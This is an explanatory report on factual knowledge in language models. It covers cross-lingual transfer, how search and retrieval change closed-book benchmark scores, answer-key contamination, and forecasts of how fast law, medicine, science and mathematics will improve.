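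Script mattered here too. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts well between languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages in the test. Its lowest score was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese, and its highest was 100%, from German to Indonesian. The test has only 16 German questions, so scores for individual pairs are unreliable. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to other languages and 59.6% from other languages to Hindi.

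Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family kept answering more questions correctly in both languages, but their transfer rate largely levelled off at 14 billion parameters. The largest model, about five times that size, had a transfer rate only about 7 points higher. This may understate the benefit of size, because larger models had learned more of the facts, and the additional ones may have been harder to transfer.

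Hints brought out some knowledge that models otherwise failed to recall. Goldman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with increasing amounts of help:

| Information in the prompt | Correct in both languages |
|---|---|
| Question only | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% |
| Title of the source article as well | 47.4% |
| The passage in the source language | 94.3% |

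The last result shows that the model could understand a passage in one language and answer in another, so translation was not the main obstacle. The title helped even without the passage, which suggests that the model had stored some of the facts but had trouble recalling them from the translated question. But a title can also narrow down the possible answers.

### Locally written questions

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, used questions written separately for 31 languages. For each language, they took passages from its most visited Wikipedia pages, excluded topics well known worldwide, and had native speakers write 500 questions. Other people checked the answers, and translators put the non-English questions into English.

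Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with an average of 34.4% and a gap of 34.8 points between its best and worst languages. With 250 questions per language in the published results, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points across the 31 languages even if the model were equally good at all of them, so most of the gap is probably real. But not all of it reflects the model's knowledge. Tagalog had the second-highest average across models, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were easier.

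Gemini scored 6 points higher on the local questions in the local language than in English, even though models are usually stronger in English. Of the questions it got right in at least one language, it got only 46% right in both. These figures imply that it could answer roughly 42% of the local questions in at least one language, compared with 34% in the local language alone. Part of the inconsistency could come from the scoring, which required the exact wording of an accepted answer.

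Bengali, Urdu and Hindi were exceptions to the general pattern. Bengali ranked 26th for average score across models when the questions were in the original languages, but 4th when they were in English. Hindi rose from 14th to 5th. Models evidently held much of this local knowledge, perhaps because there is plenty of English text about South Asia, but had trouble using it in the local language.

### Translation and culture

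Poor translations can make a model look less knowledgeable. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared human and machine translations of the same questions and found that machine translation lowered every model's average. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 4.4 points on average and 21.6 in its worst case.

Even a perfectly translated question tests the same knowledge as the original. MMLU has a section on US history, for example, so a model that scores well on a Yoruba translation of it has shown that it can use knowledge of the United States in Yoruba, but not that it knows much about Nigeria. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) labelled questions as culturally sensitive or neutral and found that the ranking of models changed on the sensitive ones.

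INCLUDE, a test with questions in 44 languages, relies less on translation from English. According to a comment on Hacker News' *System Card* that quotes Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. If the quotation is accurate, the most capable models also do well on questions from outside the English-speaking world. But those questions may be less obscure than the ones in ECLeKTic.

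Chinese SimpleQA shows how the choice of test affects a model's apparent knowledge. DeepSeek's V3 was well behind GPT-4o on the English SimpleQA, but V3's own score was 43 points higher on the Chinese test. More Chinese training text could help explain this difference, but the two tests have different questions, so the difference can't measure the effect of the data mix. Comparing models with each other on both tests is more informative, because all the models answer the same questions on each test.

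### Ways to improve transfer

There is only weak direct evidence that thinking helps models transfer facts between languages. GPT-5's thinking version did somewhat better than its direct-answer version on translated MMLU, but better reasoning could explain that. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 92.7% on Artificial Analysis' test, only half a point below the leader, so thinking is not essential for high scores on such questions.

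Translating the question into English before answering could also help. On a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b's score rose with translation from 74.1% to 77.8% in Arabic and from 75.6% to 76.1% in Bengali, according to *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite* on the leaderboard site Wizwand. With translation, the model scored 74.4% in Swahili and 78.2% in English. The English score rose by 0.8 points even though those questions needed no translation, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

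For a language with little text, starting from a multilingual model is usually better than training from scratch. Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models both ways. Depending on the language, the model trained from scratch needed between 144 and 283 billion tokens to overtake the one that started from a multilingual model. They measured only loss, though, so the multilingual model's advantage may have been more in grammar and general skills than in facts.

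### Cause or correlate

A language's share of training text affects how well a model handles it. When He and colleagues changed the mix of languages, the loss changed too. Share explains factual recall less well, partly because how often a model sees a fact also depends on the total amount of text. Llama 3 trained on over ten times as many tokens as Llama 1, so a language with 0.01% of the tokens would have supplied 140 million to Llama 1 and 1.5 billion to Llama 3, if Meta could find that much text.

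A language with a larger share of the training data is also more likely to have a tokeniser that suits it and reliable translations of test questions. Indonesian benefits from sharing an alphabet with English, regardless of its share. Comparing scores across languages can't separate these effects from the effect of share, and nobody has yet varied a language's share in a large model's training data, held the rest constant and measured recall of facts.

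Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is good evidence that a language's small share of naturally occurring text need not limit a model's recall of widely known facts. Anthropic may have boosted Yoruba's share in training or added translated text, but it doesn't disclose its language mix. To recall local facts, a model needs training text that states them, but the South Asian results suggest that this text can be in another language. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about Gujarat in Gujarati might therefore benefit from adding English documents about Gujarat as well as more Gujarati text, as long as the model can recall in Gujarati what it learned in English.

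## Do search tools make closed-book knowledge tests irrelevant?

A model with a search tool can look up a fact that it never stored or can't recall, whatever the language of the question, so closed-book scores poorly predict how often a product with search will answer simple factual questions correctly. The scores still matter when a model can't search, and they measure knowledge that helps a model choose what to search for and which results to rely on. Researchers have only begun to measure how much that knowledge helps when every model has the same search tool.

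### How retrieval works

Retrieval adds outside text to a model's prompt to help it answer. In the simplest version, a program compares the user's question with the passages in a fixed collection of documents and pastes the best match in front of the question. Some programs use methods that match words and give more weight to rare ones, such as the standard method BM25. Others use a neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related texts.

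A single lookup is often not enough. One question in FACTS Search, a Google test, asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers without naming them. Probably no single passage gives all three years, so the model has to identify each boxer and then find his birth year.

To do this, the model needs to write its own queries. *AdaSearch* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which instructs the model to reason each time it receives new information. When the model lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers. A program detects the markers, sends the query to a search engine and adds the top results to the text. The model then continues from there, and can search as often as necessary before giving its final answer.

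Early systems either retrieved text before the model began to answer or prompted the model to alternate between searching and reasoning. *Search-E1* (2026) explains that more recent work trains the model to decide when and how to search. Search-R1, for example, uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, much as reasoning training does in mathematics.

### SimpleQA and FACTS with search

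In 2025, several developers reported SimpleQA scores above 90% for models with search. One of these models was DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, whose predecessor V3 had scored 24.9% without search. Because a few of the questions are faulty, a score in the 90s is close to the maximum. With search, SimpleQA mostly tests whether a model can find a page that the question writers had already found.

The size of the gain depends on the search system as well as the model. *Look It Up* (2025) found that built-in web search substantially raised the accuracy of every model it tested. But on one of its two question sets, accuracy was higher still with a simple pipeline that searched Google for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. One possible reason is that models with built-in search decide whether to search, and sometimes decide wrongly.

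*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models both closed-book and with search. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test, has 2,104 questions that interest ordinary users, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five open models answered none of the questions correctly. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts. Every model used the same search engine, Brave.

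| Model | Parametric, correct | Parametric, declined | Search, correct | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 5.1% | 60.0% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 14.4% | 67.3% | 4.7 |

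Across all 15 models, accuracy varied by 61 points on the closed-book test but by only 24 with search. GPT-5 mini was 47 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro without search and 4 points ahead with it. GPT-5 mini's closed-book score was low partly because it declined two-thirds of the questions; it got half of the rest right. But Grok 4 Fast attempted most of the questions, got only 18% of those right, and still scored 67% with search.

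The two scores correlate at about 0.5, which drops to about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, the leader on both tests. Closed-book accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of how well most of these models answer difficult questions with search.

The way Google chose the questions probably weakens the link. Cheng and colleagues removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which left few questions that a model can answer from memory alone. For some groups of questions, they also removed those that Gemini models could answer with search. This may have lowered the Gemini 2.5 models' scores relative to those of other companies' models.

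The two tests have different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. Google made one small comparison on the same questions while building the test. It gave current Gemini models a group of two-step questions about obscure subjects, and they scored 30% without search and 38% with it, so a search tool was far from enough for questions of this kind. One of them asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special status to a drug identified only by its database number.

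### Answer keys on the web

Any model that can search might find a test's answer key while taking the test, even if someone posted the key after the model's training ended. In a closed-book test, published answers help only models that trained on them.

For example, the FACTS paper prints the question about the boxers with its answer, 5821, so a model that searched for the question's wording could find the paper and copy the number without identifying any of the boxers. SimpleQA's questions and answers are also public, so scores above 90% with search may include some copied answers.

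Keeping questions private is the main defence. Google has withheld 994 of the 1,884 FACTS Search questions, and Kaggle, which hosts the leaderboard, runs the tests. Testers can also check how a model got its answer. Artificial Analysis gives no points for an attempt at FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test in its index, if a scan of the model's actions suggests that it looked up the solution.

A related weakness of older tests is that models may already know the answers. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compared one attempt with search to several attempts without it on six established tests, including Natural Questions. As the number of attempts grew, models without search often matched or beat those with it. The study concludes that such tests may exaggerate the role of search. However, the comparison favours the models without search, because they get credit if any attempt is right.

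### The case for relying on search

Search helps most with rare facts, which models are worst at recalling. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) created PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 on these questions and on PopQA as a whole.

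Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models would not help much with rare facts. Smith and colleagues later found that larger models do recall rarer facts, but recall improves so slowly with size that search still has an advantage.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, while a model that uses a tool can recall an unlimited number. Storing the founding years of twice as many museums takes about twice as many parameters, but a model with a lookup tool only needs to learn how to write the query and copy out the answer, so the same parameters would work for any number of museums.

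Houliston and colleagues also found that teaching existing language models to use tools worked better than fine-tuning them on the facts. But a tool can provide unlimited facts only if the model's query identifies the right record and the database contains it. Those conditions aren't met when, for example, a search engine returns a page about the wrong museum.

Developers usually wait until post-training to teach models to search. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) taught this during pretraining. A small model inserted search queries into ordinary documents, often just before a name, date or quantity, and a search program added passages from a collection of 134 million web documents. The researchers then trained new models to predict the documents and the queries, but not the search results, so training didn't push the models to memorise the results.

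With search, the researchers' 400-million-parameter model outscored SmolLM3-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on eight sets of factual questions. SmolLM3-3B had no search tool but had used about 6,700 times as much pretraining compute. In a fairer comparison, where both models received search results, a 1.4-billion-parameter version matched or beat a conventionally pretrained model with 3.3 billion parameters on every set.

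The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed taking this further. In a June 2025 post, he described a race to build a "cognitive core", "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in LessWrong's *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*). According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he expected such models to run all the time on every personal computer.

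Karpathy returned to the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, by Gawronsky, quotes his prediction that in 20 years a billion-parameter model could hold a productive conversation. Karpathy said the model might have to look up facts, but it would detect when it needed to.

Small models can already abstain reliably, as MiniCPM5-1B does on AA-Omniscience. The harder part of Karpathy's proposal is removing factual knowledge without removing knowledge the model needs to reason.

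### Choosing queries and judging results

A model needs some knowledge of a subject to search for it well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms and technical terms, which a model has to interpret before it can write a useful query. "ACL", for instance, is a knee ligament in medicine and an access control list in computing. A model that misreads the term will search for the wrong thing and may find pages that are accurate but irrelevant to the question.

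Poor search results can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On PopQA, GPT-3 answered 34% of questions correctly without retrieval and 41% with one retrieved paragraph. That seven-point gain combines 17% of questions that retrieval fixed with 10% that it spoiled. Mallen and colleagues also recorded how often the paragraph contained the right answer, which makes it possible to work out GPT-3's accuracy in each case:

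| | Paragraph contains the answer (42% of questions) | Paragraph lacks the answer (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 51% | 22% |
| GPT-3 with the paragraph | 84% | 10% |

When the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about half, so it would have done better to ignore the paragraph. Most of the questions that GPT-3 got wrong because of retrieval came with such a paragraph. Newer models and search engines probably make this mistake less often, but a model can reject a false or irrelevant result only if it has some reason to doubt it, which might come from other search results or from what the model already knows.

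Training a model to rely on search results may make this harder. Ponkshe and colleagues gave their models passages that contradicted well-known facts, and the search-trained models followed the passages more often than the conventional ones did. The researchers consider this an advantage because a model should accept new information when the world changes, but it would be a problem if the passage were wrong.

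Some questions also require a model to combine facts before it can form the right search. In the thyroid case from MMLU, a search for "low calcium after thyroid surgery" would probably lead to the parathyroid glands. The model would still have to work out that their blood supply matters, trace the damaged artery and interpret the albumin result. It could search for each of these facts, but only after identifying them as relevant.

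### Same search tool, different models

Researchers can measure how much a model's own knowledge adds by keeping the search system the same and varying the pretraining. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each question, the same program retrieved five passages from a separate collection of up to 20 billion tokens.

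They first measured the loss on the correct answer, and estimated how much retrieval reduced it:

reduction in loss = C × N^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the collection, all in billions. The researchers fitted the other values separately for each test. On SimpleQA, δ was 0.81, so a model with ten times as many parameters and the same number of tokens per parameter benefited only about 15% as much (10^−0.81). The value of ζ was 0.39, so models with more pretraining tokens per parameter also benefited less. By this measure, search largely makes up for missing knowledge.

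Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests generally showed the opposite pattern, with larger and more heavily pretrained models gaining more from retrieval. This can happen because a retrieved passage may also make wrong options more likely. Suppose it raises a small model's probability for the right option from 1% to 4%, and for a wrong one from 2% to 6%. The loss falls sharply, but the model still picks the wrong option. A larger model might go from 20% to 30% on the right option and from 25% to 26% on the wrong one, which makes its answer correct even though its loss falls less.

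This is the most direct evidence that pretraining helps a model use search results, but it comes from small models. The six tests are multiple-choice and cover mainly school science and common sense, so the finding may not apply to short factual questions without answer options.

Singh and colleagues also tried retrieving only text that the models had already seen in pretraining. For models with 728 million parameters or more, this preserved 72% to 92% of the reduction in loss. Search therefore helped mostly by giving models text they had trained on but had not stored well enough to use. In another test, they wrote queries with the answer in mind. This improved retrieval on knowledge-heavy questions but made little difference on the others, so better search can't replace a model's ability to reason with what it finds.

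### Cost and access

Searching takes time and money. The models in the FACTS test averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question, and each search adds text for the model to process. In the study by Mallen and colleagues, adding one paragraph nearly doubled the response time of a 6-billion-parameter model.

Mallen and colleagues reduced the cost by retrieving only when a question's subject was unpopular. GPT-3 then used BM25 retrieval for 40% of PopQA questions, while small models used retrieval for almost all of them. Retrieving selectively could halve the cost of using GPT-3 and raise accuracy by avoiding misleading passages on subjects it could already answer questions about. The most accurate selective system scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated every question the same way. The costs are from 2022, but a model that recalls more facts should still need fewer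 searches.

Sometimes a model can't search the web. A laptop may be offline, or a hospital may forbid staff from sending queries that could reveal patients' details to an outside company. A model can still search local files, such as a copy of Wikipedia or an organisation's own documents. AA-Briefcase, another test in Artificial Analysis' index, sets tasks from simulated business projects and provides thousands of files but no internet access, so any general knowledge that isn't in the files has to come from the model.

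### What closed-book scores still predict

A closed-book score is the best available predictor of how a model will do on similar questions when it doesn't search, even if it could. It also gives some idea of how often the model will need to search. It only weakly predicts accuracy with search, so anyone choosing a model for a product that always searches should give more weight to tests such as FACTS Search.

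The hallucination rate may be as useful as accuracy for this purpose, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to look it up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, may be particularly suitable for tool use. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving the models tools.

Artificial Analysis has kept closed-book tests in version 5.0.1 of its index, alongside tests in which models work with files, code and other tools. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score, and the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. HLE-Diamond, half of which tests knowledge, makes up 10%, so a quarter of the index comes from questions models must answer without looking anything up.

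## What do the different sources of progress imply for how fast each domain will improve?

Models will probably keep improving faster in mathematics and other domains where answers can be worked out and checked than in domains that depend on obscure facts. Reasoning training and longer thinking quickly raise scores on problems that can be worked out, while closed-book recall of rare facts has depended mainly on larger models, which take longer to train and cost more to run. A forecast for law or medicine therefore needs separate assumptions about reasoning training, thinking time and model size, and about how much of the work in that domain is recall.

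### How fast each input is growing

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. But most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which works out to less than 1.6-fold growth a year. Both rates include all compute in the final training run, nearly all of which was pretraining until recently.

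The leading US companies rarely disclose model size or the amount of training text, so DeepSeek is a better guide to both. The table compares V3, from December 2024, with V4-Pro, from April 2026:

| | V3 | V4-Pro | Increase in 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.4-fold |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion | 1.3-fold |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion | 2.2-fold |
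| Pretraining compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9-fold |

These figures show how much text DeepSeek used. The total stock of usable text is harder to measure, and developers can't expand it by buying more chips. Epoch AI lists a shortage of high-quality pretraining data among the things that could slow the growth of training compute. Developers can generate synthetic text, which can help a model learn a known fact by repeating it in new wording. But it can't supply an arbitrary fact, such as a museum's opening year, that no source states.

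Reinforcement-learning compute has grown fastest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Most earlier models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so at that pace the two would be equal after eight months. After that, each tenfold increase would multiply the cost of the whole training run several times. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that such growth probably could not last much more than a year.

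The newest models also do a lot of thinking when they are used. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model generated 275 million output tokens on the company's Intelligence Index, nearly four times the median for comparable models. It took 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13. The token count includes answers and commands as well as thinking, and the figures compare models at a single point in time, so they don't show how fast the amount of thinking is growing.

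Extra effort raises scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 of the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Three-quarters of that index is office work, coding and science, so the gain is weak evidence about recall.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

According to Epoch AI, new reasoning methods gave OpenAI a cheaper way to improve its models. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost much less because post-training was still a tiny part of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods reduced the pretraining needed for the same performance by about ten times. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that costs $20 million to pretrain and uses the new methods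 for the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because doing so would have required more experiments, computing time and high-quality post-training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. The reduction in compute applies only to the final training run. Experiments use a lot of compute, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 did.

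The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and Epoch AI warns that it depends on the benchmark. The saving seems to have been much smaller for factual recall, if there was any. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on coding and many other tasks but scored 12 points lower on SimpleQA.

We would expect such a drop if OpenAI had saved compute by making the model smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenfold cut in pretraining compute reduces the number of parameters by a factor of about 3.2. On Li's probes, where each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points, that would lower the score by about 8 points. The actual drop was larger, though SimpleQA is a different test and OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size.

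Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The record since then is too incomplete to check this. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates next to scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but lists none for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
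| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no estimate | 159 |

DeepSeek matched GPT-5's index score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also tied at 39% on AA-Omniscience, so total training compute did not predict factual knowledge here either. The tie could be because xAI used much of Grok 4's compute for reinforcement learning, if it did so, or because the models differ in their training text or in how well they recall stored facts.

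GPT-5.5's higher score on AA-Omniscience, 57%, would fit a return to larger models. It would also fit better data or better recall.

### A worked forecast for factual recall

Li's line makes it possible to estimate how much larger a model would need to be to reach a given score. If size is the only thing that changes,

size ratio = 10^(gain in points / 15.9)

Doubling the parameters adds 15.9 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.8 points. Gaining the 12.4 points from GPT-5.5's 82.6% to 95% takes 10^(12.4/15.9), or about six times the parameters. If developers' largest models grew at the same rate as DeepSeek's, 2.4-fold every 16 months, this sixfold increase would take about 33 months, until early 2029.

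The compute needed depends on how developers add the parameters. Adding only experts would leave training compute almost unchanged. Making the whole model six times as large would take six times the compute if the amount of text stayed the same, and 36 times if the text grew in proportion. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 36-fold increase would take a little over two years.

Even if the line held, a model six times as large as GPT-5.5 could score anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%, because the line's 90% band extends about eight points in each direction. The projection could also fail for three more basic reasons.

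#### Flattening tiers

A model that answered every question correctly in the first six of Li's seven tiers would need 65% on the seventh to average 95% overall (0.95 × 7 = 6.65). The best models score at most about 28% on the seventh tier, which would limit their average to about 90% even with perfect scores on the other six.

The overall slope of 15.9 hides this problem because it is an average of the seven tiers' slopes. A model that already answers nearly everything in the four easiest tiers can improve only on the other three, which together add about 4.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a gain of 12.4 points would take nearly 500 times as many parameters.

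That is probably too pessimistic, because accuracy on the middle tiers rose steeply once models were large enough, and the hardest tiers may do the same. But if only model size changes, sixfold is more likely to be too low than too high. Some seventh-tier questions may also have wrong or ambiguous answers, which would make 95% even harder to reach.

#### Better recall

Developers could instead help a model recall more of what it has already stored. If better post-training added 5 points, the remaining 7.4 would require about a threefold increase in parameters instead of a sixfold one. Thinking alone raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the same probes by 17 points, more than the line predicts for a tenfold increase in size.

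GPT-5.5 may already have most of this benefit, though, since OpenAI trains its models to think before answering. Recall also stops improving once the model can produce everything it has stored, whereas a larger model can store more.

#### Search

Search lets a model answer questions about facts it can find but doesn't know. GPT-5.5 missed 17.4% of the points on Li's probes, so search would have to recover about 71% of those points, without spoiling any correct answers, to raise its score to 95%. Search seems able to recover a fact such as a town's founding year when an official website lists it, but it is less likely to succeed when few pages mention the subject or several people share a name. It could raise the score immediately, without any change to the model's parameters.

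### Law, medicine, science and mathematics

All four fields contain both kinds of question, but they differ in how easily a program can check a worked answer:

| | Mainly recall | Mainly derivation | Automatic checking of the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Name a Privy Council case from 2020 | Decide whether a contract lets the buyer cancel | Rarely possible |
| Medicine | Give the code for a rare disease | Infer which artery a surgeon damaged | Possible for exam questions, harder for real patients |
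| Science | Give the heating value of coal coke | Predict how a physical system will behave | Often possible |
| Mathematics | Say who first proved a little-known lemma | Prove the lemma | Usually possible |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, but on the knowledge half Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. That 8-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 500 questions.

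These scores show how well leading models do now, but not how fast they are improving. The knowledge questions could just be harder, since the test's makers had no common scale for matching the difficulty of the two halves. Separate scores for each half, using the same questions over several generations of models, would be much better evidence of how fast models are improving.

Mathematics is the clearest case for fast progress because programs can check numerical answers and formal proofs, which lets developers give models practically unlimited graded practice. The best models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but still miss about a third of the recall questions in AA-Omniscience. Scores on derivation tests are now so high that measuring further gains will require much harder problems.

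Progress in science should resemble progress in mathematics where problems have definite answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September because leading models had saturated it. GPT-6 Astra, using a tool for running code, scored 72% on the 40 hardest problems in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. It also led Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whole research workflows, with 63%.

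But these science scores still depend heavily on the model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 20% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The small reasoning models of 2025 nearly matched large ones in competition mathematics, but that doesn't seem to extend to long research tasks, even in fields that rely on derivation. This may be because these tasks require specialist knowledge at many steps, or because a single mistake can spoil the result.

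In medicine, exam-style diagnosis should improve with reasoning training, while recall of rare diseases and drug interactions should depend more on model size and search. Reading medical images fits neither category. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on tasks that people find easy and traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Extra thinking helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. The pictures were everyday scenes, not scans, but the result is a reason not to assume that progress in medical reasoning will carry over to radiology.

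Law will probably be the slowest of the four without search. Its facts are specialised and differ between countries. They also change when courts or legislatures act, so a larger model trained on old text can accurately recall a rule that no longer applies. Legal arguments are also hard to grade automatically, which limits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that there is a limit to how fast developers can build training tasks. Building them is likely to be even slower in a field where experts must write the grading criteria.

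Legal work with documents may improve much faster, because a model that is given the contract and the relevant statute needs less stored knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes a test of this kind, built by the company Harvey, with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas. Work scores zero if it contains a material claim that the source documents don't support, even if it meets every criterion.

Published scores aren't enough to rank the four fields by how well models know the facts in each. Artificial Analysis presents AA-Omniscience results for law, health and science as colours that compare each model with the best one in that field. The colours show which models are strongest in law, but not whether models know law better than medicine.

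### Does one general factor forecast just as well?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so forecasters may not need to separate knowledge from reasoning. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why test scores rise and fall together. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which is roughly the amount of variation it accounts for, measured in units of one test's variation. With ten tests, a factor with an eigenvalue of 7.5 accounts for 75% of the variation.

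*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks collected by Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. A loading of 1 would mean the factor completely explained the benchmark's scores.

To decide how many factors are real, researchers often compare their eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only the first factor, whose eigenvalue of 9.53 was far above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The second factor's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. According to the paper's full title, structural and predictive tests disagree about economic benchmarks, so finding a clear single factor doesn't establish what a benchmark can forecast.

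Some analyses find more than one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a factor that accounts for almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors passed the comparison with random data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) kept five factors. The number depends on which tests and models researchers include.

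The choice of tests matters especially for knowledge. Factor analysis finds only variation that tests share, so if only one test in a set measures factual recall, whatever is distinctive about recall looks like noise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, but only one of those tests, MMLU, mainly measured knowledge. MMLU-Pro, which was not among the five, had a correlation of 0.04 with HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The study suggests that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, though the correlation could also be low if HumanEval scores were bunched near the maximum.

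A dominant factor also leaves room for differences that matter in practice. Suppose scores on a knowledge test and a reasoning test have a correlation of r, and put both on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. Then

share explained by one factor = (1 + r)/2

standard deviation of the difference between the scores = √(2(1 − r))

If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, one factor explains 90% of the variation, but the difference between a model's two standardized scores still has a standard deviation of 0.63. On tests where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 9 points, slightly more than the knowledge gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

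Larger differences occur too, so a model's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work in a terminal, with 67%. On HLE-Diamond it scored 37%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

Past correlations between benchmarks may also exist because developers usually increased parameters, text and post-training together. If so, a single factor will forecast scores well as long as developers keep doing this. It is probably the better way to predict the average score of next year's leading models, because it relies on fewer assumptions that could be wrong. It works poorly when a developer changes only one input. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini were released within a month of each other, and GPT-4.5 scored higher on SimpleQA but lower on AIME, so a single number for each model could not have predicted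 both results.

### How weights change a composite index

A composite index combines several kinds of progress, so its growth depends on how much weight it gives each one. Suppose that in one year knowledge scores rise by 5 points and all other scores rise by 20. For the same models, an index that gives knowledge a tenth of the weight would rise by 18.5 points, and one that gives it half would rise by 12.5.

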